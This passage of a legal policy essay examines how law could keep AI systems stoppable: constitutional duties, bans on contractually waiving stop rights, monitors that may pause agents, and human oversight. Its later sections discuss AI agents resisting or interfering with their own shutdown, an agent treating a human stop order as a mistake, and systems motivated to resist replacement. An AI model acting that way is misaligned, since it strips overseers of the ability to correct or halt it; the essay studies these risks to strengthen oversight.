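A country could put a general duty in its constitution and leave the details to legislation. The clause might read: "The state shall ensure, as far as science and technology allow, that people can promptly stop advanced AI systems that endanger life. Legislation shall determine how." The legislation would define the systems, name the authorities and impose duties on companies, so the constitution itself wouldn't need to bind companies.

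The clause would matter most if a new majority repealed the statute without replacing it. A court could then find that the state had taken no precautions. Courts would probably tolerate smaller rollbacks, such as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, if the legislature had reasons and set a new date. The clause would therefore guarantee minimum precautions, and lobbying over anything stricter would continue.

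Published weights are a harder case, because nobody can recall the copies. The words "as far as science and technology allow" keep the clause from requiring the impossible. They also raise the question of whether the state should let companies publish the weights of the most dangerous models. On *Kalkar*'s reasoning, parliament should decide that question itself.

German environmental law has a similar arrangement. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations, and leaves the means largely to legislation. In 2021 the Constitutional Court found Germany's climate law inadequate because it didn't specify in enough detail how emissions would fall after 2030. The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to fix the problem, and parliament passed new targets within months.

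The AI clause would be easier to adopt in Germany than in the United States, but it would change less there. German law already imposes a duty to protect life, so the clause would mainly make clear that this duty includes being able to stop AI systems. In the United States, *DeShaney* leaves little room for such a duty, so the clause would change much more, but 38 states would have to approve it. A federal statute is far more realistic there, perhaps with amendments to some state constitutions.

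### Who could sue?

The clause would also need to specify who could enforce it, since courts have often turned away people worried about a general danger. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court rejected the complaints of four individual women because they hadn't shown that climate change affected them intensely enough, but it let their association sue. In US federal courts, a claimant generally needs a concrete personal injury, so fear of a future AI catastrophe would rarely be enough. Article 20a creates no individual right, so the people who challenged the climate law had to rely on other constitutional rights.

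Associations should be able to sue under an AI clause if they are independent and work on the issue. Shany observes that enforcement by individual victims is largely ineffective when the harm is dispersed and hard to see. A patients' association could compare hundreds of postponed scans, which no single patient can do. Individuals should also be able to sue if they face a particular danger, as the farmer living near the Kalkar site did. A parliamentary minority could be a third claimant, since a quarter of the Bundestag's members can already ask the Constitutional Court to review a federal statute.

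A successful claimant would usually win an order requiring the legislature to improve the law by a deadline. That is too slow for a patient who needs her appointment back this week, so the statute should let her go directly to the regulator or an ordinary court.

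## Can the right be signed away in a contract?

A business can usually give up a legal right by contract unless the law prevents it. A hospital might, for example, promise a provider never to suspend its booking agent in exchange for a lower price. A statute that gives hospitals and patients clear rights may therefore achieve little if a supplier's standard contract removes them. Legislators who want to prevent this should say in the statute that the right cannot be waived, and older laws offer several ways to word such a ban.

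### Why the law blocks some bargains

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) classifies rights by how their holders can lose them. Under a property rule, a buyer must pay a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy the right without the holder's consent by paying a value that the state sets. An inalienable right can't be transferred, even if both sides agree. A single right may have all three kinds of protection. For example, a woman can sell her house, the government can take it for compensation, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale she made while drunk.

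One reason to forbid a sale is that it would harm people who have no part in it. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner selling to a polluter. The neighbours might be willing to pay him not to sell, but each would prefer the others to pay, and organising them all would be expensive. If the pollution clearly does more harm than good, they argue, the state's best option is to prohibit the sale.

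The hospital's bargain could harm its patients in the same way. As an invented example, suppose the provider offers €20,000 a year off the price if the hospital gives up its right to suspend the agent. Suppose also that giving up the right adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of delays that cost patients €50 million. The patients' expected loss is €50,000 a year, more than twice what the hospital saves. The hospital still has a reason to sign unless it expects to pay for the harm itself.

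Calabresi and Melamed also describe "self paternalism", in which people limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Hospital managers might welcome a rule that keeps them from trading safety for a discount in a bad financial year. True paternalism is harder to justify, because the state decides it knows better than the person what is good for her. Another reason courts and legislators often give is that one side may be too weak to refuse the other's terms.

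These reasons apply to some holders of the right better than others.

| Holder | What it might sign away | Best reason to block the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Person using her own agent | The power to switch it off | She can't negotiate the terms or foresee what the agent will do |
| Patient | Having a human take over her case | If she refuses, she may lose the service |
| Hospital | Suspending the agent or sharing its logs | Patients who never signed may suffer |
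| Employee of a developer | Reporting a danger or halting a test | She needs the job, and outsiders may suffer |
| Developer | Withdrawing a dangerous model from customers | Outsiders may suffer |
| Regulator | Ordering a stop | The power belongs to the office, so the official has nothing to sell |

The case for barring waivers is weakest when a person uses her own agent, since she bears most of the risk. A developer's promise not to withdraw a model needs careful treatment because customers also need protection from being cut off. EU legislators want banks' technology contracts to prevent suppliers from suspending service merely because the authorities are rescuing or winding down the bank, provided the bank keeps paying. A hospital could reasonably ask for similar protection during a price dispute. The law should invalidate such a promise only when it would require the developer to keep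 supplying a model that has become dangerous.

### What a ban would cost

A ban on signing away the right is much easier to defend if it protects patients than if it protects the hospital chain from itself. A large chain with good lawyers may understand exactly what it is giving up and might resent being denied the choice, which would be a strong objection to a rule meant for its own protection.

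A ban on waivers may also raise prices. Calabresi and Melamed note that when the law forbids sellers to exclude liability for defective products, people injured by the products gain, while everyone else pays more. A provider that must let every hospital suspend its agent and must admit inspectors will probably pass on the cost. This works rather like compulsory insurance. Some small clinics might decide they can't afford the agent.

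Other useful agreements could disappear. A provider might reserve computing capacity for a hospital only if the hospital commits to three years of payments. If the hospital could get out of the whole contract just by mentioning safety, the provider would have good reason to refuse. The law can avoid most of this problem by protecting the hospital's right to stop the agent while still requiring it to make the payments.

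Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban presented as serving the public can conceal a benefit to a particular group. Their example is zoning that preserves open space, supposedly for the good of the poor, but mainly benefits people who already live in the suburbs. A large AI company can afford lawyers and staff to handle compulsory inspections more easily than a new competitor can, so legislators should be wary if the biggest providers ask for elaborate contract rules.

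### How other laws prevent waiver

The simplest way to stop a right being signed away is to declare void any contract term that removes it. *Article 8 Continued application of other legal provisions* of the European Union's 2009 Software Directive does this for certain rights of software users, including the rights to make a necessary backup copy and to study or test how the program works. It also protects the right to decompile a program (work back from the finished program towards readable code) when this is necessary to make other software work with it. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) has a similar rule for lawful users of databases.

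A rule like this protects the hospital even if nobody there read the contract. But it only removes bad terms, so it won't give the hospital access to the agent's logs if the contract doesn't cover them. The right to study a program is also of limited use when the program runs on the provider's servers and the hospital never receives a copy.

A provider could also leave the right intact but make it expensive to use. California's AB 692 addresses a similar tactic in employment. According to Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025), it voids certain terms in workers' contracts that may restrict competition without openly forbidding it, including terms that make workers repay a debt if they leave. An AI law would need similar wording to cover a fee for stopping the system.

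After a problem has occurred, someone may also offer the holder money to give up the right. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a night watchman had left his job without receiving the overtime pay that federal law required. Two years later, the bank offered him the $423.16 it owed in overtime if he released all his claims. He signed and took the cheque, then sued for the equal amount that the law added as damages for late payment.

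The Court let him claim the money despite the release. It held that people can't waive a right granted in the public interest if doing so would defeat the purpose of the law. Congress had passed the wage law because many workers lacked the bargaining power to protect themselves. The statute didn't mention waiver, but the Court didn't take that to mean waiver was allowed. In a companion case, a box-factory worker had accepted $500 when both sides knew his employer owed him more, and the Court held that release void too.

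An AI statute shouldn't rely on judges to reach the same conclusion, since a hospital is much less vulnerable than a night watchman. The statute should also say what happens to settlements. The Court left open whether workers and employers could settle a genuine dispute about what the law required. The Employment Law Group's summary, *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil*, says a court or the Labor Department must supervise any waiver, which goes further than the judgment. Supervision would still be sensible for AI. A hospital and its provider should be able to settle a dispute over last month's suspension, but the provider shouldn't be able to pay the hospital to keep quiet about a continuing danger.

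### Rights that a contract must contain

EU financial law goes further by requiring useful contract terms as well as banning harmful ones. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*. Under Article 28, a bank must ensure that it can end a technology contract if, for example, the supplier commits a serious breach, there is evidence of weak risk management, or the arrangement prevents authorities from supervising the bank effectively.

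Article 30 requires further terms when the service supports a critical or important function. The bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator must have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other contract or company policy may hinder those rights. If inspecting the supplier would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another way to provide assurance. The smallest financial firms may also agree to leave inspections to an independent third party that the supplier appoints.

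Legislators noted in a recital to DORA's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) that, without such rules, financial firms often struggled to negotiate suitable terms or to enforce audit rights already in their contracts. Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, called the phrase "unrestricted rights of access" in the new wording "very troublesome" and thought it seemed to contradict another law.

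DORA makes the bank responsible for obtaining these terms. If the bank signs a contract without them, it breaks the law but probably doesn't gain the missing right against its supplier. An AI law could avoid this by treating every contract as if it contained the required terms. That would particularly help small clinics, few of which could persuade a large provider to change its standard contract.

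### Consent and gagging clauses

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people more room to consent. Article 22 protects them from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person explicitly consents, but the person keeps the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. If the decision uses health data, a contract alone isn't enough, and the organisation generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

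A patient who ticks a box on a booking website might therefore let the hospital's agent decide when she is seen but keep her right to ask for a person. This is a sensible model for individual patients, because those who want an agent to arrange their appointments can have one without giving up human help if something goes wrong. It wouldn't work for the hospital's right to suspend the agent, because by waiving that right the hospital would be consenting to risks that fall on others.

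Secrecy agreements require a different rule, since a regulator can't act on a danger that staff aren't allowed to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. It also prohibits developers from punishing those staff for reporting. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

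However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear which employees count as safety staff, and that the fine for breaking these rules is at most $10,000 per violation. The rules also leave out contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The protection also applies only to employees whose contracts come under Californian law.

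### Foreign law and foreign arbitrators

Suppose a Belgian hospital buys an AI booking agent from a provider in California. Under the contract, Californian law applies and disputes go to an arbitrator in San Francisco. If Belgian law voided promises not to suspend an AI system, the provider could argue that the Belgian rule doesn't apply.

Some protective laws leave room for this argument. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (*Article 25 Imperative nature of the Directive*) prevents consumers from waiving their rights, but only if the law of an EU country governs the contract. Other EU rules often preserve consumers' protection when a contract chooses foreign law. The hospital usually can't rely on those rules because it isn't a consumer. For the same reason, it can't use the *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)*, which protects people acting outside their trade or profession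 from unfair terms they didn't negotiate.

Under the Rome I Regulation, which determines which country's law governs a contract in EU courts, parties can generally choose any law they like. But under Article 9, a court may still apply its own country's overriding mandatory provisions. These are rules that the country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests, and they apply to every situation within their scope, whatever law the parties chose.

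The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Ingmar* (2000), before Rome I existed. A Californian company had ended its contract with a sales agent in Britain. The contract specified Californian law, but EU law entitled commercial agents to payment when their contracts ended. The Court held that the company couldn't avoid that rule by choosing Californian law, because the agent had worked in the EU.

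A legislature should state, with reasons, that its ban on waiver is overriding, meaning that it applies even if the contract chooses foreign law. A court might hesitate to apply it that way if the ban seemed designed only to make contracts between businesses fairer. The court would have much less reason to hesitate if the statute existed to protect outsiders such as patients and the public.

Article 9 is less dependable when a court in another country hears the case. A French court hearing the Belgian hospital's case could give effect to Belgium's overriding rule if the parties had to perform the contract in Belgium and the rule made that performance unlawful. The Belgian statute would therefore be safer if it prohibited providers from enforcing a promise not to suspend, as well as declaring the promise void. Courts outside the EU don't apply Rome I.

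Arbitration adds another difficulty, because an arbitrator in San Francisco may give little weight to Belgian public policy. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed arbitrators in Japan to hear a Puerto Rican car dealer's antitrust claims. But it warned that it would reject an agreement whose choice-of-law and choice-of-forum clauses together made a party give up its statutory remedies in advance.

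Courts can also intervene after the arbitrator has decided. In *Eco Swiss* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that national courts must annul an award that breaches EU competition law if they would annul one for breaching national public policy. Under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing arbitration awards, a country may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own public policy. If the provider won damages from the Belgian hospital for suspending the agent, the provider would probably have to collect them in Belgium, where a court could apply this exception.

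### Testing one contract

A statute could combine these techniques in four short rules:

1. A contract term has no effect so far as it directly or indirectly excludes, restricts or penalises the good-faith use of a right under this Act to interrupt, inspect or terminate an AI system.
2. Nobody may release such a right in advance. Parties may settle a genuine dispute about its past use if the regulator approves.
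3. Every contract to supply an AI system includes the rights listed in the Schedule, whether or not the parties wrote them down.
4. This section protects people whom AI systems used in this country may harm. It applies whatever law the contract chooses, and courts and arbitrators must apply it even if neither party raises it.

The Belgian hospital's contract contains four terms that conflict with these rules in some way.

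| Term in the contract | Effect of the statute | Wording that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| "The service will be available 99.9% of the time. Whoever causes further downtime pays the other party €2,000 an hour." | Valid for ordinary breakdowns, but not for good-faith safety stops | "Downtime excludes any period when either party stops the service in good faith to prevent harm, or an authority orders a stop. The party stopping the service must record its reasons at the time." |
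| "The hospital shall not disclose any information about the service to anyone." | Void against regulators and authorised inspectors | "Both parties shall keep information about the service confidential, but may disclose it to a regulator or to an authorised inspector who is bound by confidentiality." |
| "The hospital shall not suspend the service during the three-year term." | Void for good-faith safety stops | "The hospital may suspend the service to prevent harm. It shall promptly inform the provider and continue paying the fixed fee, unless the provider's fault made the suspension necessary." |
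| "Californian law governs this contract. An arbitrator in San Francisco shall decide all disputes." | Valid, except where it would displace the statute | "The arbitrator shall apply the Act's rules on stopping and inspection, and may award money but may not order anyone to restart the service." |

The original downtime term discourages hospitals and providers from pausing a dangerous agent, though it looks harmless because hospitals want a reliable service. It requires 99.9% availability, which allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A hospital that paused its agent for 48 hours would owe nearly €95,000, and a provider that paused the agents at 300 hospitals with the same contract would owe them more than €28 million. The revised term removes this reason to leave a dangerous agent running. The provider could still be liable for harm caused by a defect, which gives it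 a reason to stop the agent sooner.

Contracts keep the secrecy term partly because providers have secrets worth protecting. A recital reproduced with the European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) also makes regulators' inspections of banks' suppliers subject to the protection of confidential information. Under this approach, regulators can still inspect, but confidentiality limits what they may do with what they learn.

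The hospital owes the fixed fee in the third term whether or not the agent is running, so the fee is not a charge for suspending it. But a 10% discount for hospitals that go a whole year without a suspension would make hospitals pay for using the right, so the word "indirectly" in the first rule should invalidate that condition.

Some disputes will remain. A hospital might suspend the agent to force the provider to lower its price, then claim it was worried about patients. That would be bad faith, and the provider should be able to recover its losses. It would make sense to put most of the burden of proof on the provider, as in California's whistleblower law, because a hospital that fears having to prove its motives may wait too long to suspend the agent. The provider might also retaliate by refusing to renew the contract. The four rules don't prevent this, and a ban on retaliation would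 be hard to enforce because the provider could give commercial reasons for its decision.

### When the hospital can't manage without the agent

A hospital can keep all its legal rights over the booking agent and still be unable to use them. After five years with the agent, it may have let most of its clerks go and cancelled the extra telephone lines. If the agent then starts postponing cancer appointments, suspending it could mean that nobody gets an appointment. Declaring contract terms void won't help, because no term has taken away the hospital's right to suspend the agent.

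DORA is meant to prevent this kind of dependence in banks. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a bank must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must also have a tested plan for leaving the contract without disrupting its business. The contract must require the supplier to continue the service for a transition period while the bank moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house.

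A transition period helps a hospital that wants to change providers next year, but it is little use to one that needs to stop the agent this afternoon, because the dangerous service would continue in the meantime. That hospital needs a fallback that works immediately, such as a daily copy of the appointment list and enough trained staff to run the most urgent clinics by telephone. Perez's proposed reforms also include fallbacks that don't rely on AI. Running the clinics without the agent for one day a year would test the plan.

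This preparation costs money, and the hospital probably bought the agent partly to employ fewer clerks. The law could limit the cost by requiring a fallback only for services where an interruption might endanger people. The hospital would need one for cancer appointments, but it could probably manage for a week without an agent that answers questions about parking.

Dependence weakens public powers too. As a last resort, financial regulators can make a bank suspend its use of a critical technology supplier or end the contract. But they must consider whether this would threaten the bank's operations, and they must give it the time it needs to adjust, which may be longer if it depends more on the supplier.

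### When governments sign the contract

Governments can also give up their powers by contract. Under section 5(d) of California's SB 53, the law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbade a developer to disclose anything about a model, the developer might argue that it couldn't report a dangerous incident to California. The word "strictly" should keep this exception narrow, but a state official may not be allowed to read the contract that the developer says creates the conflict.

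American courts have long limited governments' ability to bargain away their powers. In 1867, Mississippi gave a company permission to run a lottery for 25 years, and later banned lotteries. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban, saying that "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals". A government that promised an AI company never to stop its models would probably still have the power to stop them.

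A government that keeps the right to stop an AI system may still have to pay damages when it exercises that right. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the federal government liable for breach of contract after Congress changed banking rules that regulators had promised to apply to certain savings institutions. Officials who sign an AI contract should therefore state in it that a lawful safety stop is not a breach.

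Trade agreements can also restrict inspection. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government generally can't demand the source code of software owned by a company from another member country as a condition of allowing its sale or use. The article makes an exception for specific investigations and inspections, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. So a regulator could probably examine a model after an incident, but a law that required every foreign developer to hand over its code before release might violate the agreement. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code.

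Investment treaties usually leave governments free to act but may require them to compensate foreign investors. After Germany accelerated its exit from nuclear power in 2011, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall and three other companies about €2.4 billion in a settlement that also ended the treaty case. A smaller country might hesitate to terminate a foreign company's AI system if it feared having to pay similar compensation. New treaties could exclude claims over good-faith safety stops, as long as a company could still challenge a mistaken or discriminatory stop in the country's own courts.

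## Can the decision to stop be handed to an AI system?

A hospital that can't sign away its right to stop an AI booking agent could still lose control of the agent by letting other software decide when to use that right. Software can still be useful for monitoring, since it could compare every booking within minutes, while a clerk may need weeks to notice a pattern in postponed cancer appointments. The law can let AI systems handle much of the monitoring and stopping, provided none of them may decide whether a person's order to stop takes effect.

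### Four tasks, one of them off limits

| Task | In the hospital | Should the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a danger | A monitor flags that the agent keeps moving cancer follow-ups | Yes |
| Recommending a stop | The monitor advises a pause and gives its reasons | Yes, if staff can check the reasons against other evidence |
| Carrying out a stop | The monitor revokes the agent's password, on a person's order or at a limit people set beforehand | Yes for a pause; only a person should order a termination |
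| Deciding whether a human order binds | The agent treats the clerk's order as a mistake and carries on | No |

Software is probably better than people at some kinds of detection. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most of an agent's violations three or four steps before they happened. But a monitor can miss problems, so a clerk who sees one shouldn't have to wait for the alarm.

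American stock exchanges already stop trading automatically, generally for fifteen minutes, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. People chose the threshold and the length of the halt in advance. A hospital could similarly tell its monitor to pause the agent if it moves more than twenty cancer follow-ups in one day.

Telling the monitor to pause the agent "whenever you think best" would hand over much more of the decision. That may be acceptable for an hour-long pause, since staff can quickly undo a mistake, but it would be reckless to give the monitor the same discretion over deleting a model's weights.

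### A machine may stop, but may not resist a stop

These answers amount to a rule that a machine may stop an AI system but may never refuse, delay or reverse a stop that an authorised person has ordered. The rule makes sense because a needless pause usually does less damage than leaving a dangerous system running, and a person can lift the pause. The terms "refuse", "delay" and "reverse" each need some care, though.

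An agent that is banned from refusing stop orders should still obey only people with the authority to give them. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger using someone else's display name needed something to check who he was. But if the agent does the checking itself, it can reject an order that goes against its interests. The separate verification system that Perez proposes would avoid this, provided it checks only the person's identity and authority.

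A rule against delaying a stop shouldn't force an agent to halt at a dangerous point. An agent that is halfway through swapping two patients' appointments might need a few seconds to finish or undo the swap. Engineers should set the steps for doing this, and the maximum time they can take, before anyone uses the agent. The agent shouldn't be allowed to extend that time during an emergency.

The rule for reversing a stop is the easiest to define. If a person ordered the stop, only a person should lift it, although the order could include an expiry time. Software that restarts the agent at that time is following the order, not judging whether it was right.

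Perez points out that certified flight-control systems already override pilots, an apparent counterexample to the asymmetric rule. The rule would allow these systems to prevent a pilot from putting an aircraft into a dangerous position, as long as the crew could switch off the protection. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why crews need that ability. On two flights, software relying on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died.

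The half of the rule that lets machines stop things is also open to dispute. Some researchers want an agent neither to prevent its own shutdown nor to cause it, because an agent that shuts down whenever a clinic is hard to schedule isn't much use. Others would accept an agent that encourages its own shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic. A separate monitor avoids part of this problem, because the booking agent doesn't control when the monitor steps in. But a faulty monitor could needlessly pause agents at 300 hospitals, so the law should limit how long an automatic pause can last before a person reviews it.

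### When would a machine accept a veto?

The rule would matter less if engineers could build systems that always let people stop them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have a reason to allow this. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person veto it.

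Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and switching off is worth 0. These numbers are invented, but they show how the game works:

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is the average of 10 and −8, which is 1.
- If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and vetoes the bad one. The expected value is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5.
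- If she chooses wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, the good action yields 10(1 − *e*) on average and the bad one −8*e*. The expected value of deferring is then 5 − 9*e*.

Deferring therefore beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 4/9, or about 44%. Most people could manage that.

But the result depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, then by the same calculation it should defer only if the person errs in fewer than about 0.8% of cases. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

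The toddler example is a good reason to specify who may give the order, but not to let the car assess every passenger's judgement. In the game, the robot defers only while it estimates that the person is reliable enough. A hospital's legal power to stop its agent can't depend on how the agent rates the clerk, and it has to include the power to stop the agent by mistake.

### Thornley's three theorems

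The off-switch game assumes a robot that is trying to help. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers a wider class of agents that can interfere with their own shutdown button. He says an agent "prefers" something if it acts as though it does, whatever is going on inside it. Under conditions that look fairly innocent, such as having consistent preferences and planning ahead, he proves three theorems. Roughly, they say:

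- An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it. An agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these two preferences.
- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

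Suppose a highly capable booking agent aims to keep the calendar full all year. A shutdown in March would leave nine months of empty slots, so the agent might try in January to make a shutdown harder. An agent that considers only today's bookings has much less reason to do this, but it is also worse at planning a year of clinics.

Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI agent might likewise take an urgent request as evidence of danger, or have learned to respect what people want. Thorstad argues that showing people couldn't stop a system on the verge of catastrophe would also require showing that the system would be badly confused about people's wishes or largely indifferent to them.

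That is a fair criticism of arguments that go straight from the theorems to human extinction. Legislators have a simpler problem, which is that nobody can guarantee an AI system will stop when told to. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, although, as Perez cautions, the tests don't show how common this is in ordinary use.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make agents more likely to obey a shutdown command. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, require that an agent always rank complying with the command above blocking it. Perez explains that their mathematics implies no ordinary penalty is enough, because a large enough reward for finishing the task could outweigh it. Obedience therefore has to rank above every other goal. Even then, the equipment around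 the agent must be able to handle a sudden halt.

Thornley proposes an agent that compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it has no preference for running longer. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful. In a simple computer game, an agent trained this way chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could collect far more coins in the long one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a different objection, that such an agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

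Research into agents that don't resist being stopped is worth pursuing, because they are safer than agents that do. But an inspector can't confirm by examining an agent that it is willing to be stopped, and a later update might change that willingness. The law should therefore require controls outside the model that the agent can't alter.

### When a human signature means nothing

The asymmetric rule puts a lot of trust in people. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for.

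One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check less themselves. They follow its bad advice and also fail to act when it gives no warning. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

People sometimes overrule algorithms, but often in the wrong cases. American judges frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors.

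Overseeing an agent is harder than checking a single score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. It also argues that long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983 when she wrote that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

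In the off-switch game, such approval adds no value. If the person approves everything, she allows the −8 action as well as the +10 one, so the expected value falls back to 1, the same as if the robot never asked.

A human decision is a formality unless the person has time, information, competence and authority. If the booking agent proposes 600 changes in an eight-hour day, a clerk who does nothing else has 48 seconds for each. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that slowing a system to a pace people can supervise may be necessary, but notes that this makes the system less valuable. The asymmetric rule partly solves this problem, because software can pause the agent within a second and the clerk can take an hour to decide whether to restart it.

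She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If its records show that patients cancelled, she should be able to check the hospital's own copy of the appointment list or phone a few of those patients.

Competence requires practice at spotting mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The hospital could also plant a few false recommendations in the clerk's ordinary work to see how many she catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating overseers to keep them attentive, and maintaining the skills they would need to work without the agent.

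The clerk has real authority only if she can reject the agent's advice without harming her career. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns about productivity targets that reward staff for quickly accepting what an AI system produces. A hospital that counts how many bookings she approves per hour discourages her from reading them. She must also want to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists motivation, alertness and self-control among the requirements for an effective overseer.

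Green would require government agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. Legislators could apply the same idea to stopping AI systems. If a hospital claims that a person decides when to stop its agent, it should have test results to support this, such as the share of planted errors that person catches. Someone who signs every form but misses most of the errors isn't providing oversight.

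### Nuclear weapons, coal mines and telephone charges

US policy already calls for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end their use. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI shouldn't compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on using them. That provision is a statement of policy and doesn't create an offence. A 2023 bill would have barred funding for nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it.

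The comparison works best for terminating a frontier model and deleting its weights, which is also rare and hard to undo. A person should have to order that explicitly, and silence shouldn't count as consent. The comparison works less well for a short pause, because waiting for a senior official might let the harm continue.

American constitutional law also limits how far the government can hand its power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that Congress had given private people power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own.

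In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a different arrangement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private non-profit company to help run a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The company estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set what telecoms companies must contribute. The Court found no unlawful delegation because the company was subordinate to the FCC, which kept the authority to decide.

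The two cases suggest how a court might treat a regulator that relies on AI, though neither involved AI or limits what a hospital may delegate. If Homeland Security let a provider's model decide when to lift an emergency order against that provider, the arrangement would resemble *Carter Coal*, because the provider earns money when the system restarts. A model that only analysed logs and advised an official would be more like the company in the FCC case.

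The FCC case also shows why a statute should require more than the Constitution does. Under the FCC's rules, the estimate counts as approved if the agency does nothing for fourteen days. That may be good enough for telephone charges, but a named official should have to examine the evidence and give reasons before anyone restarts an AI system that has falsified its records.

### Could the system sue to stay on?

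A legislature could forbid AI systems to resist shutdown and still unintentionally let them challenge it in court. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that future systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Their argument doesn't depend on whether such systems are conscious.

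AI systems are currently their developers' property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system then has reason to resist, and threatening to punish it does little to deter it if it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

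They argue that trade could change the incentives. People might offer a system computing power to pursue its own goals in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. If both sides expected many more such bargains, each would have something to lose by attacking. A right not to be arbitrarily shut down wouldn't have this effect by itself. People couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as systems became more capable, and it would mostly benefit one side at the other's expense.

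The three rights wouldn't necessarily give a system a claim against its shutdown. Corporations have all three, yet a court can dissolve a corporation. But a system's lawyers could try to base such a claim on these rights. If the system had paid for a year of computing power, switching it off before the year ended might be a breach of contract. If it owned its weights, deleting them might be unlawful destruction of its property.

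A law granting these rights should therefore state that a lawful safety stop is neither a breach of contract nor a wrong against the system. At most, the system could be protected by what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, which would let someone claim money on its behalf after a mistaken stop. No court should be able to order people to keep the system running while they argue about the danger.

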